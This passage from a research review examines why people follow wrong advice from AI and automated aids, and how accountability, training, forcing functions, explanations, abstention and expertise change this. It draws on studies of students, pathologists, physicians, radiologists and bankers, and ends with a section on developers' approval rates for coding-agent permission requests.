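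Still, people followed the robot after seeing it fail. In further trials, they refused to follow only when the robot made an error during the emergency itself, and even then some followed. This resembles the results from the life-support simulation. People may have thought that a robot could be bad at finding a meeting room and still know the way out of the building. They also had to choose quickly in an unfamiliar situation, whereas the workers sorting pictures could rely on a lifetime of seeing dogs and chairs.

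### Why a good adviser's errors are hard to learn about

People can learn from errors only if they meet some. If an adviser is right with probability a on each case, and its errors are independent, then

Pr(no errors in n cases) = aⁿ

An adviser that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of making no error in 20 cases, so more than a third of its users would see no error over those cases. An adviser that is right half the time has about a 0.8% chance (0.5⁷) of making no error in 7 cases, so almost all of its users would see at least one.

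A run without errors is weak evidence about how good an adviser is. An adviser that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of making no errors in 20 cases. One that is right 95% of the time makes half as many mistakes, but it is only about three times as likely to get all 20 right, with a 36% chance.

People take even longer to learn which cases to doubt. Suppose a person needs to see ten errors before noticing that most of them involve handwritten forms. That takes 20 cases on average if the adviser is right half the time, and 200 if it is right 95% of the time. With the more accurate adviser, the person would also have to remember errors that came, on average, 20 cases apart.

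Experiments usually make it much easier to learn that an adviser makes mistakes. Shaw and Nave combined feedback with payment, and their chatbot was wrong about half the time, so most people who used it would have encountered an error within a few puzzles. Jones and colleagues' worst assistant was wrong four times in a row. An adviser that is right 95% of the time would begin with four errors only about six times in a million. The large effects of feedback in these experiments are good evidence that people respond to obvious failure, but people would probably learn more slowly about a system that seldom fails.

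Most experiments give people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten studies gave outcome feedback in any condition, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't. If an adviser is right 95% of the time, about one person in five would see no errors in 30 cases, even with perfect feedback.

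Berger and colleagues compared people using AI with the better performer of the two working alone, whether person or AI. The combination did slightly better in studies with feedback (by 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly worse in those without it (by 0.17), but neither result is clearly different from zero. The studies also differed in many other ways, so feedback may not explain the difference. They compared overall performance, which could improve even if people accepted just as much wrong advice.

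Learning slowly about an adviser does less harm when the adviser is good. Someone who copies every answer from an adviser that is right 95% of the time gets only five in a hundred wrong. Slow learning matters most when a few of those errors are very serious, as they might be in medicine, because people could come to serious harm before anyone has seen enough errors to learn from them.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

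Feedback in the laboratory usually comes within seconds. Jones and colleagues note that people may wait a long time to learn whether financial, dietary or career advice was good, and may never learn whether advice on some historical or personal questions was right. The outcome may also be hard to interpret. Someone who follows an AI's advice on a job application and gets no interview doesn't know whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better.

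People find it even harder to assign blame when several systems give advice. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people played six games with recommendations from several AI advisers and learned the outcome only at the end of each game. They could tell from a low score that something had gone wrong, but not which recommendation had caused it. A person in that position could lose trust in a good adviser and keep following a bad one.

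Sometimes people can't see the outcome of the option they rejected. Lu and Yin give the example of college admissions, where nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done. Suppose a model recommends admitting 50 of 100 applicants and rejecting the other 50, and is wrong about 2 of the first group and 10 of the second. Its accuracy is 88%. A college that follows all of the model's advice will see 2 failures among 50 students and may conclude that the model is right 96% of the time. More years of the same feedback would not correct this. The college would have to admit some applicants against the model's advice to discover the other errors.

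## Do accountability, answering first, training or explanations work better?

When results arrive too late to teach people much about an automated adviser, an organisation can instead hold them accountable for their decisions, ask for their answer before the advice appears, teach them about the mistakes people make with automated aids, or change what the adviser shows. The best-measured of these steps reduced how often people followed wrong advice by about a quarter to a third. Payment with feedback had about the same effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. The tasks differ too much to rank the measures, but some cheap and popular ones, such as an on-screen reminder to verify, seem to have very little effect.

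### Having to answer for the decision

Accountability means that people expect to justify their actions to someone else. Like payment, it gives them a reason to check advice, though they risk embarrassment rather than money. In Skitka's first flight experiment, students who said that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map also followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). But they were asked afterwards, and having followed the aid throughout might well have led them to say so.

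Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with students in a flight simulation. Students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Being accountable for the joystick tracking task or for speed did not have the same benefit. That makes sense, because people who have to explain only their tracking aren't judged on whether they obey a wrong directive.

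Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, cite that result as a reason to expect the same in hiring. They asked people to choose applicants using a dashboard that analysed the applications and made recommendations. Some participants received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some were reminded that the decision was their responsibility. The reminder did not make people check the applications more thoroughly. Telling people they are responsible may have little effect if they don't expect anyone to ask about their decision.

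Accountability also did not improve airline pilots' performance when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed it in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, whatever group they were in. Perhaps pilots already feel answerable for a flight, so an experimenter can add little. But Mosier and colleagues looked for the link with felt accountability only after seeing the main result, and conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more.

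A small experiment with 52 students had a more encouraging result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. They made more errors with the less reliable aid only when they weren't held accountable.

Accountability probably slows people down. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), people who expected to justify their strategy took longer over a task they shared with an AI, although the task did not test whether they followed wrong advice. Accountability could also make people rely more on the system at work, if "the system recommended it" is easier to defend than "I overrode the system". An organisation that wants people to check advice would have to ask them about the advice they accepted as well as the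 advice they rejected.

### Warnings and lessons about error

Skitka's second experiment tested three kinds of instruction, an on-screen prompt and the presence of a second crew member. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They each did four simulated flights with the monitoring aid and received the same warning about its errors as before. The researchers told one group that it could check the aid's directives and another that it must. They told a third group that it must check and also taught it about people's tendency to rely too much on such aids, the two kinds of error this causes and how to avoid them.

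| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check, plus the lesson | 2.59 (43%) |

Skitka concludes that the lesson worked and the order to check did not. The lesson does seem to have worked, but it is less certain that the order failed. The report gives a test statistic of 12.8 for the differences between the groups, but the averages and spreads it lists imply about 3.8. If the lower value is correct, the lesson still did better than the ordinary instruction by more than chance would explain. Its advantage over the order to check could be due to chance, and the order may also have helped.

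Adding the word "Verify" to each directive had no detectable effect, perhaps because people soon stop noticing a prompt that appears every time. Having a second person monitor the screen didn't help either, but that person also had to work through 75 multiplication problems at the same time, so the result may not apply to a colleague whose only job is to check.

Students who had the lesson still followed more than two in five wrong directives, minutes after hearing about this mistake. The lesson also told them which mistakes the researchers were looking for, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work months later. It made no reliable difference to omission errors. Students across the groups missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce.

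Bahner and colleagues' failure training had nearly the reverse effect, helping with missed faults but hardly with wrong repairs. A lesson may be enough to make people check a directive. When the aid is silent, nothing on the screen reminds them to check, and they may need to have experienced a failure of the aid before.

Warning people that a system can make errors can at least increase checking. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who got this warning examined the applications more thoroughly than those who received only general information. They also had a higher opinion of their own decisions. People who checked more chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful people may be better at both. More checking also doesn't guarantee that someone will reject a wrong recommendation, as some of Bahner and colleagues' students showed.

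Warnings might work by lowering people's opinion of the adviser. In Skitka's first experiment, the more often students thought the aid gave wrong directives, the fewer of them they followed (a correlation of −0.44). If warnings work this way, they should also make people more reluctant to accept good advice. Skitka's second experiment can't show whether the lesson had this effect, because its reported results cover only how students handled the aid's errors.

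### Making people think before they accept

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, meaning steps at the moment of decision that push people to reason about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three of them with an AI adviser. In the first, people answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while the screen claimed the AI was processing the image. In the third, the advice stayed hidden until they asked for it.

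For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI recommended both, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a harmless ingredient.

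Buçinca and colleagues compared the three forcing designs with two ordinary ones that showed the advice and explanation at once, one of which also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. A further group had no AI. The results for picking the ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
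| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Almost all the people who stopped following the wrong advice found the right answer, since the share who gave a different wrong answer hardly changed (27% and 26%). Shaw and Nave's hurried participants seldom found the right answer when they stopped following wrong advice.

Even so, the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. People with no AI got these meals right 49% of the time, compared with 27% for those with a forcing design.

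Overall accuracy didn't improve. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. That five-point loss could be chance, but the AI was right on three of every four meals, so the loss cancels most of the 19-point gain on the meals where it was wrong. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same gain and loss would lower overall accuracy by about four points.

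The benefit was also smaller for the complete decision, which included the replacement. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people followed all of it 30% of the time with the ordinary designs and 26% with the forcing ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The three forcing designs did not differ reliably in the experiment, so there is no reason from it to prefer answering first to waiting for advice or asking for it. The designs may also work differently. People who never ask for advice can't be misled by it, so providing advice only on request could reduce overreliance without making anyone think harder. Answering first commits people to their answers, which also makes them less likely to correct their mistakes, as the low rate of corrections among Schemmer and colleagues' reviewers suggests.

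Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, people rated their willingness to use the system often at 3.78 for the ordinary designs and 3.62 for the forcing designs, and their trust at 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was reliable, though people did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

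The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. This correlation could arise because people dislike being made to think, but people who trust an AI will also tend to rate it highly and follow its mistakes under any design. A company that chose its interface by user preference might still end up with the one with which users accept the most errors.

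Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing helps mainly people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people went from getting 2% of complete decisions right to 11%, while others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups got better at picking the ingredient, the first going from 8% to 29% and the second from 9% to 26%. So the second group spotted the AI's mistake about as often as the first, but seem to have had more trouble with the second choice, which meant weighing flavour against carbohydrates.

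### Partial explanations, opposing explanations and evidence

A full explanation can discourage thought if people take its mere presence as a sign of competence. One proposed remedy is to leave part of it out, so people have to complete the reasoning themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. In both, participants saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

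People with partial explanations followed fewer wrong suggestions than people with none, but people with full explanations followed the fewest. This counts against the idea that withholding information makes people think. In both tasks, people could check a full explanation directly by adding up the lengths or rereading the sentence, so it probably saved them effort, as the highlighted paths did in the mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues. A partial explanation saves less effort. It might still work better when a full explanation is persuasive but hard to check, though these tasks didn't test that.

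Another approach is to show people an argument against the advice. Two models with similar overall accuracy can give different predictions for the same case, and an explanation can be generated for each. In *Dissenting Explanations*, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive relied less on a model's predictions when they also saw an explanation for the opposite verdict, and their overall accuracy did not fall. This is a demanding task, since even a fine for errors had not helped Haduong and Smith's participants. With an opposing explanation, people don't have to find the flaw in the advice by themselves. But the explanation has to be good, because a weak one could lead people to reject good advice.

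Another option is to give people the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online workers judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI was wrong about four of them. For every claim, people saw the verdict and how certain the AI was, and could open two documents it had based the verdict on. One group also saw a written justification of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Everyone then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

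| | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Justification of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The explanations made no reliable difference to which verdicts people accepted. With about 70 people in each group and only four wrong verdicts each, the experiment could have missed an effect of several points. But people given explanations read fewer of the documents, so they seem to have used the explanations partly in place of the evidence.

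Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully whichever explanation they saw. That is plausible, since people in all three groups accepted right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones and named the evidence as the information they used most. But all three groups had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without it. Participants could also choose to do more research without penalty, and people who have to settle on an answer might accept more wrong verdicts.

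Easy access to the evidence mattered. Warren and colleagues put both documents on the same screen, so participants could read them with one click and no search. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time.

Evidence can mislead people too. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources from the evidence, and some participants tried to judge its reliability from the writing instead. One participant tended to side with the AI when the evidence contained "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the screen didn't show where the numbers came from.

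### An adviser that sometimes declines to answer

An adviser that gives no advice when it is likely to be wrong leaves people fewer errors to accept. Suppose it would be wrong on 10 of 100 cases, and withholding advice on 20 cases avoids 6 of those errors. If people follow half of all wrong advice, they accept 2 wrong answers instead of 5. The benefit would shrink if withholding some advice made people trust the rest more, but even if they accepted all 4 remaining errors, that would still be fewer than before. However, they would have to handle the 20 cases without advice on their own.

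Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how withholding an AI's advice on some questions affects whether people accept its later advice. In a preregistered experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered each question before seeing the AI's response. One group received advice on every question, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of questions three to six. The researchers had told the second group that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, but they chose the two questions at random.

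The study measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two questions, where both groups received advice. People who rated themselves as financially skilled switched 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes given no advice earlier, and 38% if it had always given advice. Everyone else switched 68% of the time if the AI had sometimes given no advice and 73% if it always had, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated skilled people were outnumbered about three to one, so the two differences almost exactly cancel out in the full sample.

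All the advice was right, so the experiment provides no evidence about overreliance, but it does show that the selective AI reduced underreliance among self-rated experts. When their first answer was wrong, those who received constant advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while acceptance among those with the selective AI rose from 61% to 67%. Receiving advice only some of the time seems to have kept these people from losing patience with the adviser.

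However, the constant adviser may have been unusually irritating. Each question had two good answers, and on two of the middle questions, if people had already chosen one, this adviser recommended the other. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between how often the AI disagreed with self-rated experts and how much of its advice they later accepted, but only about half of the 115 self-rated experts had this adviser.

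Wolczynski and colleagues think that the silences worked by reducing the mental burden of weighing advice. Self-rated experts reported less burden with the selective AI, at 2.14 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale. But the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose. Most of the rise must have some other cause, unless it is partly due to chance.

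The experts had rated their own expertise, which also matters because the accuracy of people's first answers did not predict how they responded when the adviser abstained. An abstaining adviser might therefore make overconfident people more willing to listen, which would be useful when the advice is good. If they also became more willing to accept its remaining errors, the adviser would need to abstain on the right cases for the change to help overall.

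### The measures side by side

The table covers the measures with a result on following advice. Arrows run from the comparison group to the group with the measure, and empty cells mean there is no measurement to report.

| Measure | Following wrong advice | Following right advice | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability for accuracy or overall performance (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick) | Fewer errors | | |
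| Lesson on automation errors (Skitka) | 64% → 43% | | |
| Order to check (Skitka) | 64% → 55%, could be chance | | |
| "Verify" prompt or second person (Skitka) | No detectable change | | |
| Failures staged in training (Bahner and colleagues) | Little change in wrong repairs; far fewer missed faults | | |
| Answering first, waiting or asking for advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% → 48% | Accuracy about 72% → 67%, could be chance | 30 seconds per question for the wait; for answering first, 3 to 14 seconds per puzzle in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment |
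| Partial explanation (*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*) | Lower than with no explanation, higher than with a full one | | |
| Opposing explanation (*Dissenting Explanations*) | Lower | | |
| Written explanation added to evidence (Warren and colleagues) | 36% → 39% or 32%, could be chance | 73% → 76% or 71%, could be chance | |
| Adviser that sometimes declines (Wolczynski and colleagues) | | Self-rated experts 38% → 53%; others 73% → 68%, could be chance | |

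## Do the findings hold for trained professionals at work?

Most of the evidence on time limits, payment and feedback comes from students and online workers, who had little training in the task and often only a few cents at stake. Pathologists, physicians and radiologists also accept wrong advice in experiments. More experienced people tend to accept less of it, but they also seem to accept less of the correct advice. It is much harder to say how often professionals overrely in ordinary work, because people there seldom know which advice was wrong. The main experiments with professionals did not vary payment or feedback, so they can't show whether either would help.

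By the earlier inequality, checking advice is worthwhile when b × (v − q) > c, and a professional's job changes all four terms. Expertise raises v, the chance of being right after checking. Liability and reputation raise b, since a missed cancer can kill a patient and lead to a lawsuit, while an online worker might lose 20 cents for a mistake. But a heavy caseload raises c, because each minute spent checking one case delays another. When feedback comes late, q, how accurate the professional believes the adviser to be, can go uncorrected for years. Wolczynski and colleagues note that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out.

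Heavy workloads can also make professionals ignore advice. Wolczynski and colleagues review field research which found that clinicians accept fewer recommendations when a system produces many of them. In one study of three radiology departments, radiologists in two stopped using the AI's results because reconciling them with their own was too demanding.

### Pathologists and a ten-second clock

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 people to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Twenty-five were pathologists, two were trainee pathologists, and one worked in a pathology department. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Pathologists routinely make such estimates, usually by eye, because some genetic tests are unreliable if too little of the sample is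 tumour.

The unpaid participants judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended. The AI was a working model, not a simulation. It was very accurate on about half the images and made sizeable errors on many of the others.

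Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, someone who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, someone who had been wrong without the AI gave a right answer after seeing a right AI estimate. By this measure, the changes did slightly more harm than good. But the AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

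The 7% is not directly comparable with the 80% of wrong answers that people followed in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, because Rosbach and colleagues divided by all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. If there were 100 cases in which the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the same 38 changes would give a rate of 38%. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who puts a borderline image at 24% one day might say 27% two weeks later, and nobody repeated the task without the AI to measure how often that happens.

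Pathologists changed a right estimate to a wrong one 19 times under time pressure and 19 times without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe, because they averaged 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. However, the errors varied so widely that a difference this large between two groups of 19 could easily be chance. There is better evidence that pathologists under time pressure gave slightly more weight to the AI's estimates in general, which could help or harm them depending on the image.

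### Two more analyses of the same pathologists

*Stuck on Suggestions*, published in March 2026, reanalyses the answers of the same 28 people, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. It looks for anchoring by treating each final estimate as a weighted combination:

final estimate ≈ constant + w₁ × own first estimate + w₂ × AI's estimate

Overall, the pathologists' final answers gave a weight of 0.55 to their own estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. Time pressure lowered the weight on their own estimates from 0.57 to 0.50 and raised the weight on the AI's from 0.41 to 0.48. This shift is small. If the AI's estimate were 20 points higher than the pathologist's, the shift would raise the final answer by about 1.4 points.

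*Stuck on Suggestions* calls the influence of the AI's estimate an anchoring bias, but a weight of 0.44 isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone combining two equally accurate, independent estimates should give each a weight of 0.5. The weight also depended on the quality of the advice. It was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the pathologist had been, and 0.30 when it was further away.

This suggests that the pathologists could partly tell good advice from bad, though it probably overstates how well. A second look at an image should bring a poor first estimate closer to the truth. If the AI's estimate is also close to the truth, a pathologist who ignored the AI will still seem to have followed it.

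More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. The analysis grouped pathologists into four bands, from under five years' experience to over 15, and measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each band (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09), or about 0.18 from the bottom band to the top, though the bottom band had only two people. The measure counts movement towards both right and wrong advice, so this result doesn't show that experienced pathologists were better at spotting the AI's errors. The 2024 paper did not analyse experience.

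*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a third paper on the same experiment, tests for confirmation bias when the pathologist and the AI make similar mistakes. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. When both had erred in the same direction and were within 15 points of each other, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the pathologist's own had 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47.

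These weights are hard to interpret, because when two estimates are nearly the same, it is difficult to tell which one the final answer follows. The confidence ratings are clearer. Pathologists rated their confidence at 3.87 out of 5 when the AI gave a wrong estimate close to their own, compared with 3.24 when the AI's estimate was further away. Images that look easy may produce both more agreement and more confidence, but the result points to a kind of error that counts of changed answers miss. The 38 don't include a pathologist who was already wrong and whom the AI reassured.

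Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but report that it seemed to weaken it. In the cases they analysed, pathologists' final estimates were about 56% as far from the AI's estimate as their initial ones when they were hurried, and 65% as far when they weren't. This isn't good evidence about confirmation bias, because the same difference would appear if hurried people simply gave the AI more weight, whether or not it agreed with them.

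### Physicians who had learned about AI errors

Physicians in a randomised trial followed wrong advice from ChatGPT-4o even though all of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on the trial, which involved 44 physicians in Pakistan and ran between June and August 2025. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

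Physicians who received recommendations with errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. These averages cover all six patients, but only three of the recommendations were wrong. If the two groups did equally well on the other three patients, the errors lowered the share of correct first-choice diagnoses by about 29 percentage points on the affected patients.

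The 29-point effect is large, but not all of it is overreliance. The comparison group received correct advice, so the effect includes the benefit of correct advice that the other physicians missed, as well as any harm from being misled. A group without ChatGPT would have separated the two. The trial also cannot show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to direct physicians' attention to doubtful advice. In it, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six patients with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied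 the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The gain might be smaller in practice, because other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted but miss one that they would have made themselves. The traffic light would then be green even though the advice was wrong.

Physicians also seem to defer more when they see the advice before forming a view. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that found this in both laypeople and physicians, most strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

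Physicians can also rely on AI too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review, describes an earlier randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Experience among radiologists

The best-known evidence on expertise is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions from a supposed AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly, moderately experienced ones about 81%, and very experienced ones about 82%. When it was wrong, the figures were about 20%, 25% and 46%.

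Accuracy was about 60 points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones for the least experienced radiologists, and 37 points lower for the most experienced. In this experiment, more experienced radiologists followed wrong advice less often, and all three groups did equally well when the suggestion was right. But even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

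Wrong advice may mislead people partly by changing where they look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the share of cancers the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%, and readers looked at the cancer less often and for less time. Some of them presumably didn't examine the cancer closely enough to weigh it against the AI's advice.

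Other research also finds that experience helps people resist wrong advice. The medical-education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others. But research that Wolczynski and colleagues review found that experienced radiologists were also more likely to ignore right advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Professional forecasters likewise used an algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. The evidence is clear that expertise makes people less ready to accept advice, but more mixed on whether it helps them tell right advice from wrong.

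### What happens with real patients

These experiments can show that wrong advice causes errors, because researchers know the right answers and can randomly choose who gets wrong advice. They can't show how often such errors happen when a patient could come to harm, because it would be unethical to mislead doctors about real patients. Volunteers might take less care over a fictitious patient, or more care because they know someone is studying them. Short experiments also leave out the long queue of cases doctors face at work, and the automated advice in them is usually wrong far more often than it would be in practice.

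The largest field trial had more favourable results for AI advice. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading work. Cancers found between screening rounds, some of which the screening had missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

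So the AI's benefits for cancer detection outweighed any errors that radiologists accepted from it. The trial doesn't show how many they accepted, because its overall results combine the AI's helpful and harmful effects. Radiologists may have dismissed some cancers because the AI rated the images as low risk, while finding more cancers with its help. Reducing overreliance could therefore still be worthwhile in a programme that works well.

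*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another real-world trial, which looked for signs of copying by comparing physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and their content did not differ significantly in any of five areas, including diagnosis and treatment. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But if the chatbot was seldom wrong and physicians copied only its few errors, the notes would still look much the same on average.

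Field evidence can also show slow changes that a one-hour experiment would miss. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop. If AI caused it, relying on good advice made the doctors worse at finding growths, and so presumably less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

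### Bankers and their customers

Outside medicine, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied investment advice at a large German savings bank in September 2021. Twenty-seven experienced bankers each recommended for or against investing in each of ten personal loans, first alone and then after seeing an AI's rating of the risk of default. The researchers withheld the AI's own recommendations so that the bankers would have to think about the rating. Each banker could earn 10 euros if a randomly drawn first recommendation was right, and another 10 euros if a randomly drawn final one was right.

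The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. If the AI was right on 70% of the loans, as it was on the ten that Yang and colleagues later showed to customers, these figures imply that the bankers matched roughly 76% of its right recommendations and 55% of its wrong ones. The bankers would have made some of the same mistakes without the AI, so the 55% doesn't measure how many errors it caused.

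The bankers did this online in about ten minutes, using old loans whose outcomes were already known. This is closer to a laboratory experiment with professional participants than to their normal work. In the second stage, 130 customers in two bank branches decided whether to invest 100 euros in each of the ten loans. They knew that a lottery would select some of them to receive the actual result of one decision.

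Customers followed the advice more often when they knew that a banker had worked on it with the AI. On the four loans where the advice was identical, they followed it 79% of the time, compared with 68% when it came from the AI alone. A further online experiment suggested that people found a banker's involvement emotionally reassuring rather than expecting better advice from it. These customers earned more by following the advice because most of it was right. But the bankers had not made it more accurate, so their involvement would have made customers just as willing to follow a worse adviser. Putting a person in charge of the final decision can therefore make others defer more, even if that person doesn't catch more errors.

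### Why a high approval rate is not enough

Software developers face a similar decision many times a day when they use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code and asks permission before certain actions. Companies can easily count how many of these requests developers approve, but a rate close to 100% could mean either that nobody reads the requests or that nearly all of them are harmless.

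Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A developer who refuses only those 20 has made no mistakes. A developer who approves all 20 and refuses 20 harmless ones has accepted every piece of wrong advice, yet both have an approval rate of 98%.

The approval rate becomes informative when someone also knows how many requests were harmful. If a is the share of all requests that developers approve and e is the share that are harmful, then

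share of harmful requests approved ≥ (a − (1 − e)) ÷ e

If developers approved 98% of requests and 5% of requests were harmful, they must have approved at least 60% of the harmful ones, because they refused only 2% of all requests. If only 1% were harmful, they could have refused them all and still had the same approval rate. A company could learn more by mixing in test requests that a careful developer should refuse. It would also need to consider how serious each mistake was, because approving a bad edit that takes a moment to undo may be more sensible than spending five minutes checking it.

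## Why does some deference remain, and could it be removed without rejecting good advice?

People keep following some wrong advice largely because they can't reliably tell it from right advice. If they become more cautious without getting better at telling the two apart, they reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Payment and feedback have helped people tell right advice from wrong in some tasks, mostly ones where they could check the answer. In tasks where people had nothing better to go on than the advice, payment and feedback have sometimes led them to abandon a good adviser.

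### What caution costs

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse decisions under uncertainty, explains this trade-off. Suppose a person faces 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and the adviser is right on 80 of them. The person feels some doubt about each recommendation and overrides it when the doubt exceeds a threshold, t. Overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, because there are only two options.

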